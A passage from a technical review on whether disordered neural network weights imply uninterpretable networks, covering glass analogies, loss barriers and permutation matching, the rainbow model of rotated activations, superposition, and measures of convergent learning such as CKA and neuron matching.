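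One test of the comparison with glasses kept the overall size of the weights fixed, which was already known to suppress grokking. The network then stayed close to the settings with the largest volume throughout training, much as a slowly cooled liquid stays close to equilibrium. Another experiment used a new training method designed to explore more widely. The network learned the addition task with almost no delay, even though its weights became much larger than in the fixed-size experiment. This suggests that the delay comes at least partly from the way ordinary training moves through weight space, and that small weights are not essential for generalising.

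The evidence for a glass is still indirect. Zhang and colleagues call the comparison a hypothesis and propose using the methods of Kerr Winter and Janssen to check whether these networks behave like structural glasses. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) notes that the entropy results show generalising solutions are reachable but do not directly describe the dynamics. The memorising state also lacks metastability, which is part of the definition of glassy. Zhang and colleagues note that the state is slow to change, but no barrier holds it in place.

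Even if the comparison is right, it gives little support to the claim that successful networks are uninterpretable because they are glassy. In this account, a network is glassy when it has only memorised its training examples, and it has relaxed out of that state by the time it can handle new ones.

### Barriers between separately trained networks

Another way to test premise 1 is to ask whether separate training runs end in isolated solutions. Researchers usually check this by moving in a straight line from the weights of one network, θ₁, to those of another, θ₂, and recording the loss L along the way. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, define the loss barrier as:

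barrier = max over λ from 0 to 1 of L((1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂) − ½(L(θ₁) + L(θ₂))

Two networks with no barrier between them are linearly mode connected. But a high barrier can be misleading, because it may result only from the order of the neurons. Suppose someone averages network A from earlier with a copy whose two neurons are swapped.

| | Incoming weights | Outgoing weights | Output at x = 2 | Output at x = −2 |
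|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1, −1 | 3, 1 | 6 | 2 |
| A with neurons swapped | −1, 1 | 1, 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Average of the two | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 0 | 0 |

If 6 and 2 are the correct outputs, both networks have a mean squared error of 0, but their average has an error of (36 + 4)/2 = 20. Swapping the neurons back makes the two sets of weights identical, so the barrier disappears.

In real networks, nobody knows the right order of neurons in advance, and ResNet50, an image classifier, has about 10^55,109 possible reorderings. Ainsworth and colleagues developed methods for finding a good one. One method pairs neurons that have similar activations on the same inputs, and another compares only their weights. The researchers tested networks that had started from different random weights and been trained on the data in different orders. Matching removed the barrier between ResNets trained on CIFAR-10,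 which nobody had shown before for independently trained ResNets. It lowered but did not remove the barrier between networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection.

The CIFAR-10 result needed unusually wide networks. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) reports that matching does not remove enough of the barrier for ResNet-20, a small image classifier, unless the network is 32 times its normal width. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed solutions that no reordering could connect without a barrier, so the absence of barriers depends on which solutions training tends to find as well as on the network's design.

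A loss barrier on the straight line between two solutions doesn't prove that they are isolated, because a low-loss path around it may exist. Solutions count as isolated only if every path between them crosses high loss. *Mode Combinability* (2023) traces research on such paths to two 2018 studies that joined trained networks by bent paths of low loss.

Ito and colleagues later found that sufficiently wide networks hardly need matching. They averaged the weights of separately trained networks in their original order, then corrected the output for the loss of confidence that averaging causes. The table shows how many percentage points less accurate the averaged network was than the originals. The first two rows are for plain layered networks. Fashion-MNIST is a set of clothing images.

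| Network and data | Width compared with normal | Without matching | With matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layered network, MNIST | 16× | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Layered network, Fashion-MNIST | 16× | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 16× | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 32× | 2.7 | 5.1 |

The results show that very wide networks can lose little accuracy when their weights are averaged without matching. They varied too much between repeats to show that matching makes things worse.

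The two networks may still have learned different things. Ito and colleagues found that each layer of the averaged network produces roughly the sum of what the two original layers produce, scaled down. The averaged network therefore behaves like an ensemble, which combines the outputs of separate models. This works because the weight matrices are low-rank, meaning that each acts mainly on a small share of the available directions, which leaves room for both networks' computations. When weaker penalties on large weights raised the rank, the effect disappeared. So although the absence of a barrier is good evidence that the solutions are not isolated, it is poor evidence that they share features.

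These experiments used simple layered networks and convolutional image classifiers. Transformers also have other symmetries, such as the rotations described earlier, which reordering neurons cannot undo.

### Solutions close to a trained language model

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, provide evidence from much larger models. Instead of comparing separate training runs, they added a small amount of random noise to all the weights of one pretrained model and tested whether it got better at a task. Their measure, solution density, is the probability that such a change raises the score by at least a chosen amount m:

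δ(m) = P(score(θ + ε) ≥ score(θ) + m)

Here θ is the list of pretrained weights and ε is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 0.005 in this experiment. Across the Qwen2.5 language models, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights, solution density rose steadily with size. Most changes made the small models perform worse, while the large models had many better-performing versions near their pretrained weights.

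Gan and Isola tested 500 random changes to a model's weights on seven tasks in mathematics, programming, writing and chemistry. Most of the changed models were specialists, and the changes that most helped one task tended to hurt others. A model can therefore be in a flat region of the overall training loss even though models with nearby weights perform very differently on individual tasks.

Part of the improvement was only in formatting. On a set of school mathematics problems, each answer was chosen by a vote among the 50 best of 3,000 altered copies of a 3-billion-weight model. Of the test questions, 12.3% went from wrong to right. On another 19.0%, the original model had already given the right answer, but in a format the automatic checker rejected. Many of the nearby specialists may therefore differ from the original model more in how they present an answer than in how they find it.

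The method also depended on pretraining. It barely worked on models with random weights, and it didn't improve the smallest GPT-2 model. In a toy experiment with simple curves, small changes to a network trained on many kinds of curve produced a wide range of plausible continuations, while small changes to an untrained network had almost no effect on its output.

Gan and Isola's results count against the idea that a large model's abilities depend on one exact frozen arrangement of weights. If they did, random changes to all the weights should nearly always do damage, which is not what the results show. The results do not show how long a model takes to relax. They also cannot show whether a model trained with another seed would end up in the same region, since every change started from the same pretrained model.

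### Which networks are glassy

The comparison with glasses works best for networks that are too small to fit their training data. These can get stuck at a high loss, and they age when there is little noise. But in Kerr Winter and Janssen's experiments, even these networks showed no caging or diverging relaxation times. Overparametrised networks are glassy only in a weaker sense, because they slow down and age while the loss is falling but drift freely once it is near zero. In the mapping from neurons to spins, the untrained network is a spin glass but the trained one is not, at least near the melting temperature.

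It is unclear how much of this applies to large language models. The largest network that Kerr Winter and Janssen studied had 34,522 weights, and a model with 175 billion has about five million times as many. But the important difference between their networks was whether they could fit their training data almost perfectly, which doesn't depend on size alone. Language models usually can't, because nobody can fully predict the next word of a text and developers train the models on enormous amounts of it. A model with billions of weights might therefore have more in common with the underparametrised networks than its size suggests.

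### Why different weights are not enough

Differences between seeds do not settle the question either. Suppose a model with two weights, a and b, predicts y = (a + b)x, and the correct answer is y = x. If the loss is (a + b − 1)², it is lowest whenever a + b = 1. Gradient descent, which repeatedly moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, changes a and b by equal amounts, so a − b never changes.

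| Starting weights | Final weights | Final function |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | y = x |
| 3, 0 | 2, −1 | y = x |
| 0, 5 | −2, 3 | y = x |

The starting point alone determines the model's final weights, and each run stops at a different point along the same flat valley of the loss. The model has no frustration, metastable states or barriers, and its loss falls exponentially, without the slow relaxation of a glass.

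Training runs can therefore end with different weights because the network resembles a glass, because the solutions lie in a flat valley, or only because the neurons are in a different order. This means the seed can have a large effect on the weights even if premise 1 is false. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to match the neurons between runs, look for barriers that remain on every path they try, and measure how the weights move over time.

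## How disordered weights can produce orderly activations

Randomness in many small parts often disappears from the whole. For example, two opinion polls of 10,000 people usually give similar percentages even though they question almost entirely different people. Something similar can happen in a layer with many neurons. This is a reason to doubt premise 3 of the argument, which holds that a network's activations inherit the disorder of the weights that produce them.

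### Averages over many neurons

Suppose two layers each have n neurons, and each neuron's incoming weights are drawn independently from the same probability distribution, with a different seed for each layer. The two layers' weights will all be different, and reordering the neurons won't make the layers match, because no neuron in one has an exact counterpart in the other.

The kernel makes it possible to compare the layers without matching their neurons. For two inputs x and x′, and with a division by n so that wider layers don't get larger values, its entry is:

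k̂(x, x′) = (1/n) · Σᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·x) · ReLU(wᵢ·x′)

Here wᵢ is the list of incoming weights of neuron i. The kernel entry is an average over neurons, and an average of independent draws approaches its expected value as the number of draws grows. That expected value depends on the distribution of the weights, not on the particular weights drawn with a given seed. As the layer gets wider, the kernel therefore approaches the same values for every seed, even though the individual weights still differ.

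For example, let x = (1, 0) and x′ = (0.5, 0.866), two inputs of length 1 that are 60 degrees apart, and let every weight come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A neuron with weights (1, 0.5) has activations of 1 and 0.93, so it adds 1 × 0.93 = 0.93 to the sum. A neuron with weights (−1, 2) is inactive on x and adds nothing. On average, a third of the neurons are active on both inputs.

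*Neighborhood Sampling Does Not Learn the Same Graph Neural Network* (2025) gives the expected value for such weights. For inputs of length 1 at an angle θ, it is:

k(x, x′) = (sin θ + (π − θ)·cos θ) / 2π

At 60 degrees, or π/3, this is (0.866 + 1.047)/6.283, which is about 0.304. The formula belongs to the family of arc-cosine kernels, which *Analysis and Extension of Arc-Cosine Kernels for Large Margin Classification* (2011) relates to large networks with random Gaussian weights. Another kernel in the family gives the average of the squared product, which is 0.707 here. Subtracting the square of 0.304 leaves a variance of 0.614, so a single neuron's contribution has a standard deviation of 0.784, and the average over n neurons has a standard deviation of 0.784/√n.

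| Neurons in the layer | Expected kernel value | Spread between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.304 | 0.784 |
| 100 | 0.304 | 0.078 |
| 10,000 | 0.304 | 0.0078 |

With a single neuron, the seed largely determines the result. With 10,000, two seeds will usually agree to within a few per cent.

More similar inputs also have more similar activations. For two inputs of length 1, the settled kernel is 0.5 if they are identical, 0.304 if they are 60 degrees apart, 0.159 if they are 90 degrees apart and 0 if they are opposite. The averaging does not require Gaussian weights, although other distributions can give different expected values. *Invariance of Weight Distributions in Rectified MLPs* (2017) investigates several of these distributions.

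The averaging requires that the seed affect only which weights are sampled, not the distribution they are drawn from. Suppose some seeds led to layers in which every neuron ignored the second coordinate of the input and had weights √2 times as large on the first. In those layers, the expected value for the same two inputs would be 0.5 instead of 0.304, and adding neurons would make the difference clearer. Untrained layers meet this requirement by design, but trained ones may not. For example, the small XOR networks of Theiss and colleagues reached different solutions from different starting points.

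### Equal kernels and rotated activations

A kernel contains the length of every list of activations and the angle between every two lists. If two networks have the same kernel, their activations therefore differ only by a rotation, perhaps combined with a reflection. *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (Guth and Ménard, 2024) uses this fact to work out how the next layer's weights must differ between two such networks.

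The table shows two small networks with the same kernel on inputs p and q. Rotating the first network's activations by about 37 degrees produces the second network's activations.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Activations on p | 2, 0 | 1.6, 1.2 |
| Activations on q | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Inner product of p with itself | 4 | 4 |
| Inner product of p with q | 4 | 4 |
| Inner product of q with itself | 5 | 5 |
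| Weights of a neuron in the next layer | 1, −2 | 2, −1 |
| Total input to that neuron on p | 2 | 2 |
| Total input to that neuron on q | 0 | 0 |

The neuron in the next layer distinguishes p from q in both networks, but it needs different weights to do so. With the first network's weights, (1, −2), it would receive −0.8 and −3 in the second network. Its weights have to rotate along with the activations. In general, if φ′(x) = Aφ(x) for a rotation A, a next-layer neuron with weights w in the first network corresponds to one with weights w′ = Aw in the second, because:

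w′·φ′(x) = (Aw)·(Aφ(x)) = w·φ(x)

Comparing the next layers weight by weight would show no resemblance between these neurons, although they do the same thing. Guth and Ménard think this scrambling is largely why people call neural networks black boxes. They compared two networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random initial weights. The main directions of the second-layer weights did not line up at first, but many did after a rotation calculated from the activations. Almost all of the networks' accuracy came from the directions where Guth and Ménard could detect a match.

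Real kernels are never exactly equal, so researchers look for the rotation that leaves the smallest average error. This is Procrustes alignment:

A = the rotation that minimises the average over x of ‖Aφ(x) − φ′(x)‖²

An exact formula gives the best rotation without trial and error. Researchers have used the same method to align brain scans from different people and to align word representations from different languages.

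These rotations don't conflict with the earlier point that reordering and rescaling a ReLU layer can leave a network's function exactly the same, but rotating it in general can't. The rotations here approximately relate the activations, after the ReLU, of two layers that had different weights from the start.

### The rainbow model

The calculation above covers a single untrained layer. *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (Guth, Ménard and colleagues, 2023) extends it to deep, trained networks with the rainbow model. The model assumes that, given the earlier layers, the neurons in a layer are independent draws from one distribution, and that the weights depend on the earlier layers only through the rotation those layers introduced.

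The model gives a procedure for building a network one layer at a time. The procedure samples the first layer's weights, runs many inputs through the layer, and finds the rotation that aligns its activations with a fixed reference. It then samples the second layer's weights from that layer's own distribution, rotates them to fit the activations they will receive, and continues up to the output. Each layer introduces a new random rotation, and the next layer's weights cancel it.

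What the network has learned lies in the distributions. In the Gaussian version of the model, a layer's distribution depends only on a covariance matrix C, which records how strongly the neurons as a group weight each direction of their input. Before training, they weight every direction equally. Training makes some directions more important, and the layer's weights become:

W = G·C^(1/2)

G is a matrix of independent random numbers, and C^(1/2) stretches it along the important directions. The seed determines G, but C is the same for every seed apart from a rotation.

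Guth and colleagues proved that wide networks agree in three respects if both assumptions and some technical conditions hold. As every layer gets wider, each layer's kernel approaches a fixed kernel, its activations approach a fixed set of activations after a rotation, and the network's output approaches a fixed function. The error adds up from layer to layer, but the result doesn't require any layer to be wider than another.

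The guaranteed rate is slow. For one layer, the mean squared error after alignment falls at least as fast as n^(−η), where n is the number of neurons and η is at most 1/4. Even at 1/4, halving the guaranteed error takes 16 times as many neurons. The value of η depends on how quickly the variance of the activations falls from the most important direction to the least. In the trained networks that were measured, the variance fell so slowly that η would be close to zero, which means the guaranteed error would barely fall as neurons were added, but the activations still converged.

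Rotations align two layers better than reorderings do. Reordering matches neurons one by one, so the second layer would need a neuron with nearly the same weights as each neuron in the first, which becomes very unlikely when each neuron has many inputs. The error with reordering can therefore fall extremely slowly for high-dimensional inputs, whereas the rate that Guth and colleagues proved for rotations does not depend on the input dimension.

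The model also bears on premise 1, because rotations, unlike reorderings, can change gradually. Guth and colleagues showed that under the model's assumptions, and with Gaussian distributions, a continuous path without a loss barrier can join any two sufficiently wide networks. Such networks would not be frozen into isolated configurations, however different their weights were.

### Tests on trained image classifiers

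Most of the tests of whether trained networks behave this way used scattering networks, a kind of convolutional network. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image, and each filter produces a grid of activations called a channel. In a scattering network, the filters that combine neighbouring positions are fixed in advance, and training only sets the weights that combine channels. This restriction makes the learned weights simpler, and the networks still classified images well. One with seven hidden layers reached 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 91% for ResNet-20.

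Guth and colleagues trained these networks from different random weights and at widths that varied by a factor of 64. They rotated each network's activations to align them with those of a wide reference network, then measured the remaining error. At every layer, the error fell as width increased. They calculated the rotations on the training images and measured the error on separate test images, so the agreement did not come from fitting the rotations to particular images.

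For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, the error fell with width in most layers, but in the last few layers the relative error was still of order one at the greatest width. Relative error is the mean squared error divided by the mean squared size of the activations, so guessing zero for every activation would give 1. In these layers, the experiment did not find the agreement that the model predicts. Guth and colleagues expect it to appear in wider networks, but that is an extrapolation. These layers feed most directly into the classification, so they are a serious exception.

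In smaller scattering networks with three hidden layers, the weight covariances from different training runs had the same leading directions after alignment, and they became more similar as the networks got wider. In a layer of width 128, all but about 30 directions could be removed without reducing accuracy. A large part of the weights was therefore left over from the random initialization and did not contribute to the result.

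In the most direct test, Guth and colleagues took the covariances from one trained network with seven hidden layers, replaced its learned weights with new ones drawn from Gaussian distributions with these covariances, and rotated each layer to fit the one before. They tested the result with the trained network's output layer, rotated to fit, and with a newly trained output layer. The table gives the accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the greatest width.

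| Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained normally | 92% |
| New hidden weights, retrained output layer | 89% |
| New hidden weights, original output layer rotated to fit | 85% |

The new networks kept most of the accuracy even though none of their hidden weights came directly from training. Most fixed-kernel methods, which learn no features, stay below 83% on the same images, which suggests that the covariances contain something useful. But Guth and colleagues cite a fixed kernel that reaches 90%, so this level of accuracy may not require learned features. The new networks also lost three to seven percentage points, so the covariances did not capture everything.

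The same networks retained much of their random start. During training, the weights grew along a few important directions, while the neurons barely moved relative to each other. Given the final covariance, one could undo this stretching and nearly recover the initial weights. Premise 2 is therefore largely correct about the weights in these networks, because the seed still determined each neuron's position after training. Yet the activations agreed after a rotation, which was determined by the initial weights alone.

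The evidence for convergence up to rotation is stronger than the evidence for the Gaussian version of the model. The Gaussian version worked for wide scattering networks on CIFAR-10, but not for scattering networks of practical widths on ImageNet. It also depended on the fixed filters, because ordinary convolutional networks learn filters that respond to particular orientations, which a single Gaussian distribution cannot reproduce. Guth and colleagues suggest that a mixture of Gaussian distributions, each describing a different population of neurons, might work better for harder tasks.

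An untrained network satisfies both assumptions because all of its weights are independent, but training might break either one. Nobody has proved that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, preserves the required alignment between layers. Guth and colleagues also cite a result for networks with one hidden layer which suggests that very long training makes the neurons depend on each other. The averaging could still work with some dependence, provided that the neurons as a group approach one distribution. The tests checked the covariances of that distribution, but not all of its other properties.

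### When superposition makes random weights useful

In the rainbow model, the randomness is mostly left over from the start of training, but superposition can make a random arrangement part of the solution the network learns. An informal online write-up from January 2026 describes a small network in which this happens. The theory is unpublished and the write-up only outlines it, so the results are best treated as preliminary.

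The network is trained to remove a small amount of Gaussian noise from a long list of numbers, all zeros except for two or three ones. Each position in the list is a feature. The network has one hidden layer, which uses the nonlinear function tanh(z)³. Nearly every entry in the correct output is zero, so a network could get a low squared error by always returning zero. The author adjusted the loss to discourage this.

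When a network has more hidden neurons than features, each neuron can handle at most one feature. The trained weights of one such network were very regular, taking just five values apart from small numerical errors. The author then trained a network that had to use superposition because it had only 1,024 hidden neurons for 3,072 features. Its weights still formed a few clusters, but were scattered irregularly within each one. Both networks had the same total number of weights and trained on effectively unlimited data, so the difference wasn't due to network size or a shortage of examples.

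The proposed explanation is frustration, since 3,072 feature directions can't all be at right angles in 1,024 dimensions. The weights from the input to the hidden layer settle near 0 or roughly ±1.5, which gives a pattern of −1, 0 and +1 once rescaled. According to the outlined theory, an essentially random pattern is close to optimal. Whether the weight between a given neuron and feature is zero is random, and so is the sign of each neuron's nonzero weights. Flipping all of a neuron's incoming and outgoing signs leaves this network's function unchanged, so the pattern matters only in which features connect to which neurons.

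In a random pattern, some pairs of features share slightly more neurons than others. The remaining weights adjust to compensate, which scatters them around the centres of their clusters. The theory predicts Gaussian scatter for very large networks. In the experiment, the central cluster looked roughly Gaussian, but the outer ones seemed to have additional structure that the theory does not explain.

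The network can still remove noise because any two features interfere only slightly. As a simplified illustration, suppose each of the 1,024 neurons connects to each feature with probability 1/16. Each feature then connects to about 64 neurons, and two features share about 4. When a feature is present, all 64 of its neurons are active, and their average activation is 1. When only one other feature is present, about 4 of the 64 are active, and the average is 0.06. Even for an unusual pair that shared 12 neurons, the average would be only 0.19, which rounds to zero. The result doesn't depend on which neurons were randomly assigned to which feature, though the calculation leaves out noise and the details of the trained network.

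The theory predicts where the clusters lie and what share of the weights is nonzero, and the author reports that these predictions agree well with experiments. It doesn't predict whether a particular neuron connects to a particular feature. To learn that, a researcher has to look at the trained network, just as the engineer in the earlier example had to look at the compiled program to find the price in register 7.

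*Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) tests more directly how much the exact pattern matters. It describes a network with 50 hidden neurons trained to compute the ReLU of each of 100 features, with two features active on average. When trained with the usual squared error, the network learned only half the features. When trained with the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, it learned all 100 about equally well. Each feature activated its own set of five to seven neurons, which the paper calls its codeword, and each neuron belonged to 10 to 12 codewords.

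They then built simplified networks with three adjustable numbers: one weight for neurons in the codeword, one for all other neurons, and a scale for the output. They calculated the output weights from the input weights using a standard formula. The table compares the loss of these networks with the trained network's.

| Codewords | Loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Taken from the trained network | 1.13 |
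| Random | 1.90 |
| Random, rearranged to reduce overlaps | 1.36 |
| Evenly distributed over neurons, rearranged to reduce overlaps | 1.12 |
| No superposition, half the features ignored | about 28 |

Purely random codewords did far better than no superposition, but did nearly twice as badly as the trained network. The designed codewords in the fourth row did slightly better than the trained network's own codewords in the same simplified form. So it barely matters which codewords are used, as long as they overlap little and use all the neurons about equally. This qualifies the claim that a random pattern is close to optimal, at least in a small network. The write-up on noise removal also allows that some finer structure may make certain patterns slightly better.

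Neurons that belonged to more codewords had smaller weights, which accounted for about 67% of the variation among the large weights. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim don't fully understand the rest.

Someone who has the list of codewords can also tell from the activations which feature is present, as one test showed. The researchers moved the activations that one feature produced onto the neurons of another feature's codeword. For every pair of features with codewords of equal length, the network's strongest output was then the second feature. Another training run would produce a different list, but it would work in the same way.

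Comparing feature directions gives more stable results than comparing neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) considers networks that compress a list of features x into fewer dimensions with a matrix W and then reconstruct it as ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Each entry of WᵀW is the inner product between two features' directions, so rotating the compressed space doesn't change WᵀW. When there are many more features than dimensions and few features are active at once, WᵀW and b have similar properties across experiments. Individual entries can still differ, since a different pair of features may end up with the larger overlap.

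### From shared geometry to meaningful features

Premise 3 holds for individual neurons in both cases, but not for the relations between activations. A different seed changes which neurons respond to an input, and the list of activations looks as arbitrary as the weights. But in a wide network that fits the rainbow model, the similarities between inputs hardly depend on the seed, and in the superposition networks, a random set of neurons can still reliably indicate a particular feature. Disordered weights therefore do not show that the activations have no usable structure.

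An orderly kernel is also not enough to show that the activations have features a person could interpret. Rotating the activations leaves the kernel unchanged, so the kernel can't be used to tell which directions are meaningful. In the earlier example with French texts and questions, the four texts form a square before and after the rotation. The direction along one side of the square measures whether a text is French, while the direction along a diagonal measures how many of the two properties it has. The kernel determines the square but not which direction the network uses. To decide that, a researcher needs other evidence, such as labelled texts or tests of how a change along each direction affects the output.

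Rotations do not reveal features by themselves, but once a researcher has identified a feature's direction in one network, the rotation A that aligns the network with another shows where to look for the feature there. If the first network represents French text along a direction v, the second should represent it approximately along Av. Researchers have also looked for such rotations between separately trained transformers. However, rotations may discard useful information, since individual neurons sometimes have recognisable meanings, as Guth and colleagues acknowledge for networks trained on ImageNet.

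Two networks can also have nearly the same kernel without any training, as in the worked example with 10,000 neurons, where the weights were random. To show that training produced a shared structure, researchers have to compare it with what untrained networks already share.

Some order in trained weights comes from the data rather than the task. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained image classifiers on randomly assigned labels. The individual filters in the first layer had no obvious order, but the main directions of their covariance, estimated from 70 networks, resembled the main directions of variation in small patches of the images. The researchers proved that this alignment occurs on average in the first layer if the inputs are Gaussian and the initial weights favour no direction. They also observed it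 with real labels. Such structure may therefore reflect common patterns in images, such as gradual changes in brightness, more than how a network recognises particular objects.

Averages can also hide features that only a few neurons carry. Suppose 5 of a layer's 10,000 neurons respond to a rare chemical name, each with an activation of 1. For two texts that both contain the name, these neurons add 5/10,000, or 0.0005, to the kernel. The spread between seeds in the worked example was about sixteen times as large at this width, at 0.0078. If the name appears in one text in 100,000, both texts will contain it in only one of every ten billion random pairs.

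If one network had this feature and another lacked it, their kernels would still look the same in an ordinary comparison. The alignment error would hardly change either, because it is an average over all inputs. Drawing new weights from the layer's covariance would probably lose the feature, since five neurons have little influence on a covariance calculated from 10,000. To find the difference, researchers would have to compare the networks on texts that contain the name.

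## What independently trained networks have in common

Convergent learning is the tendency of independently trained networks to develop similar internal representations. How strong it looks depends on which differences between the networks a researcher ignores. The neurons of two networks almost never all match in their original order. Some match after the researcher reorders them, and whole layers often match much better after a rotation. But the more transformations a comparison allows, the more easily unrelated networks look alike.

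### Three ways to compare activations

Suppose two networks process the same inputs, and each has a layer with d neurons. The strictest useful comparison pairs up the neurons. If aᵢ lists the activations of neuron i in the first network across all inputs, and bⱼ does the same for neuron j in the second, the matching score is:

matching score = max over reorderings p of (1/d) · Σᵢ corr(aᵢ, b_p(i))

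The correlation, corr, is 1 if two neurons' activations rise and fall together in exact proportion, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Reordering the neurons or multiplying one neuron's activations by a positive number doesn't change the score.

Procrustes alignment allows any rotation. Its error is the average squared distance that remains between the two networks' activations after the best one.

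Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the two networks' kernels instead. Let K and L be the kernels after subtracting each neuron's average activation. In its common linear form, the index is:

CKA = Σ K(x, x′)·L(x, x′) / √(Σ K(x, x′)² · Σ L(x, x′)²)

Each sum runs over all pairs of inputs. CKA is 1 if one table is a positive multiple of the other. Rotating a layer leaves its kernel unchanged, and doubling every activation multiplies the whole kernel by four, so neither change affects CKA.

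For example, suppose a network's activations on four inputs, after subtracting the averages, are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Rotating them by 45 degrees gives (0, 1.41), (1.41, 0), (−1.41, 0) and (0, −1.41). The table compares the original network with four altered copies.

| Change in the copy | Matching score | Procrustes error | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons swapped | 1 | 0 | 1 |
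| Activations rotated by 45 degrees | 0.71 | 0 | 1 |
| Activations rotated and doubled | 0.71 | 2 | 1 |
| First neuron's activations tripled | 1 | 4 | 0.78 |

The rotated copy has a lower matching score, 0.71, even though its Procrustes error is 0 and its CKA is 1. The score falls quickly as layers get wider. If a rotation mixes d uncorrelated neurons of equal variance in equal parts, every correlation between an original neuron and a rotated one has a magnitude of 1/√d, which is 0.1 for 100 neurons.

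CKA is sometimes the stricter measure. In the last row, tripling one neuron's activations in a ReLU network and dividing that neuron's outgoing weights by three leaves the network's function unchanged but lowers CKA to 0.78.

Earlier studies often used a looser comparison. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) describes SVCCA, a 2017 method by Raghu and colleagues that compares layers up to any linear transformation, including uneven stretching. Such a comparison would count all four copies in the table as identical. It can also be too loose, because if a layer has at least as many neurons as there are test inputs, some linear map will fit almost any activations to any others. CKA, which Kornblith and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2019, has since become a dominant tool.

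### How many neurons have a counterpart

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers on ImageNet, starting from different random weights. All four used the design of AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, and their accuracies ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%. They recorded each neuron's activations on a separate set of images, treating a whole channel of a convolutional layer as one neuron. For each neuron in one network, they then looked for the most correlated neuron in the same layer of another.

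In the first layer, the best-matched neurons had correlations close to 1 with their counterparts in the other network, and the worst-matched had correlations of about 0.3. The table shows how many neurons had no counterpart with a correlation above 0.5. Its last column comes from a second experiment, in which Li and colleagues predicted each neuron's activation from a weighted sum of activations in the other network.

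| Convolutional layer | Neurons without a counterpart | Lowest prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 0.162 |
| 2 | 37% | 0.337 |
| 3 | 63% | 0.383 |
| 4 | 92% | 0.423 |
| 5 | 75% | 0.436 |

The networks therefore shared a core set of features, while other features appeared in only one network, at least as single neurons. Replacing correlation with mutual information, which can also detect nonlinear relationships, gave similar matches.

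A neuron can lack a counterpart because two networks divide the same information differently. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six neurons to represent faces where another uses five, which would leave one neuron unmatched in a one-to-one matching. The prediction experiment tested whether small groups of neurons correspond even when single neurons don't, using a penalty that pushed most of the weights in each sum to zero.

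In the second layer, sums that used an average of 2.5 neurons predicted almost as well as sums that could use the whole layer, with an error of 0.392 instead of 0.372. In the first layer, sums that used an average of 4.7 neurons had an error of 0.235, compared with 0.170 for sums that could use the whole layer. Li and colleagues concluded that small groups of neurons span similar subspaces in different networks, although the individual neurons within those groups differ.

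The evidence for shared groups is much weaker in the later layers. With the strongest penalties, the prediction error was about 0.5 in every layer, which is probably close to the score for predicting nothing. In the last three layers, even the best sums did only slightly better. Li and colleagues could not tell whether the representations differed or the fitting procedure had failed.

Matching scores also need a baseline, because untrained networks can have similar neurons too. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, compared pairs of ResNet-20 classifiers at up to 32 times their normal width. They used the covariance between paired neurons, which is similar to the matching score above. The scores for separately trained networks hardly changed with width and stayed far below 1. Two untrained networks matched better than two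 trained ones at all but the narrowest widths.

This means that a moderate matching score is not, by itself, evidence that training led two networks to the same features. It doesn't show that training removes all shared structure. Untrained neurons might match well because many respond to something simple, such as overall brightness, and training might replace them with more varied neurons.

Brown and colleagues found that the loss barriers between separately trained networks fell as the networks got wider, even though their neurons matched no better. Averaging a trained network with a random one whose weights were the same size also hurt performance less at greater widths. The barriers therefore seem to fall because wider networks are less sensitive to noise in their weights, not because their neurons are more alike.

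### Why neurons can matter without matching

If neurons rarely match across networks, individual neurons may not matter, and any rotation of a layer might work equally well. Brown and colleagues tested this with a small convolutional network that reached 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They randomly rotated a layer's values just before its nonlinear step, froze that layer and retrained the layers after it.

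Retraining could not undo the rotation. Repeating the procedure layer by layer increased error about as much as leaving those layers untrained. Rotating just one layer also did lasting damage, especially deep in the network.

The damage comes from the nonlinear step. Suppose a layer produces (2, 1) for one image and (1, 2) for another. ReLU leaves both unchanged, so the next layer can distinguish the images. Rotating the values by 180 degrees before ReLU gives (−2, −1) and (−1, −2). ReLU turns both into (0, 0), and no later layer can recover the difference. Guth and colleagues found rotations that relate the outputs of layers, whereas Brown and colleagues rotated the input to a fixed nonlinear function.

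These layers therefore have a privileged basis, since the network depends on the particular directions its neurons represent. This basis isn't convergent, because training from another seed leads to different directions that work just as well. Interpreting a single neuron can be worthwhile in one network even if no neuron in another network has the same meaning.

Which neurons form in a network's later layers seems to depend largely on its early layers. Brown and colleagues trained one network, copied its first layers into a second and froze them, then trained the rest of the second network from new random weights. Freezing just two blocks made the neurons in later layers match much better between the two networks, both in a convolutional network and in a vision transformer. Neurons in later layers may therefore differ between independently trained networks partly because those layers adapt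 to different inputs.

In language models, too, only a minority of neurons recur. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2024) compared neuron activations over 100 million tokens of text in GPT-2 models trained from five random seeds. It found that 1–5% of neurons were universal, meaning that they had counterparts in the other models that consistently activated on the same inputs. These neurons usually had clear interpretations. The models may share a larger fraction of their features, because a neuron-by-neuron comparison would miss a feature carried by a mixture of neurons.

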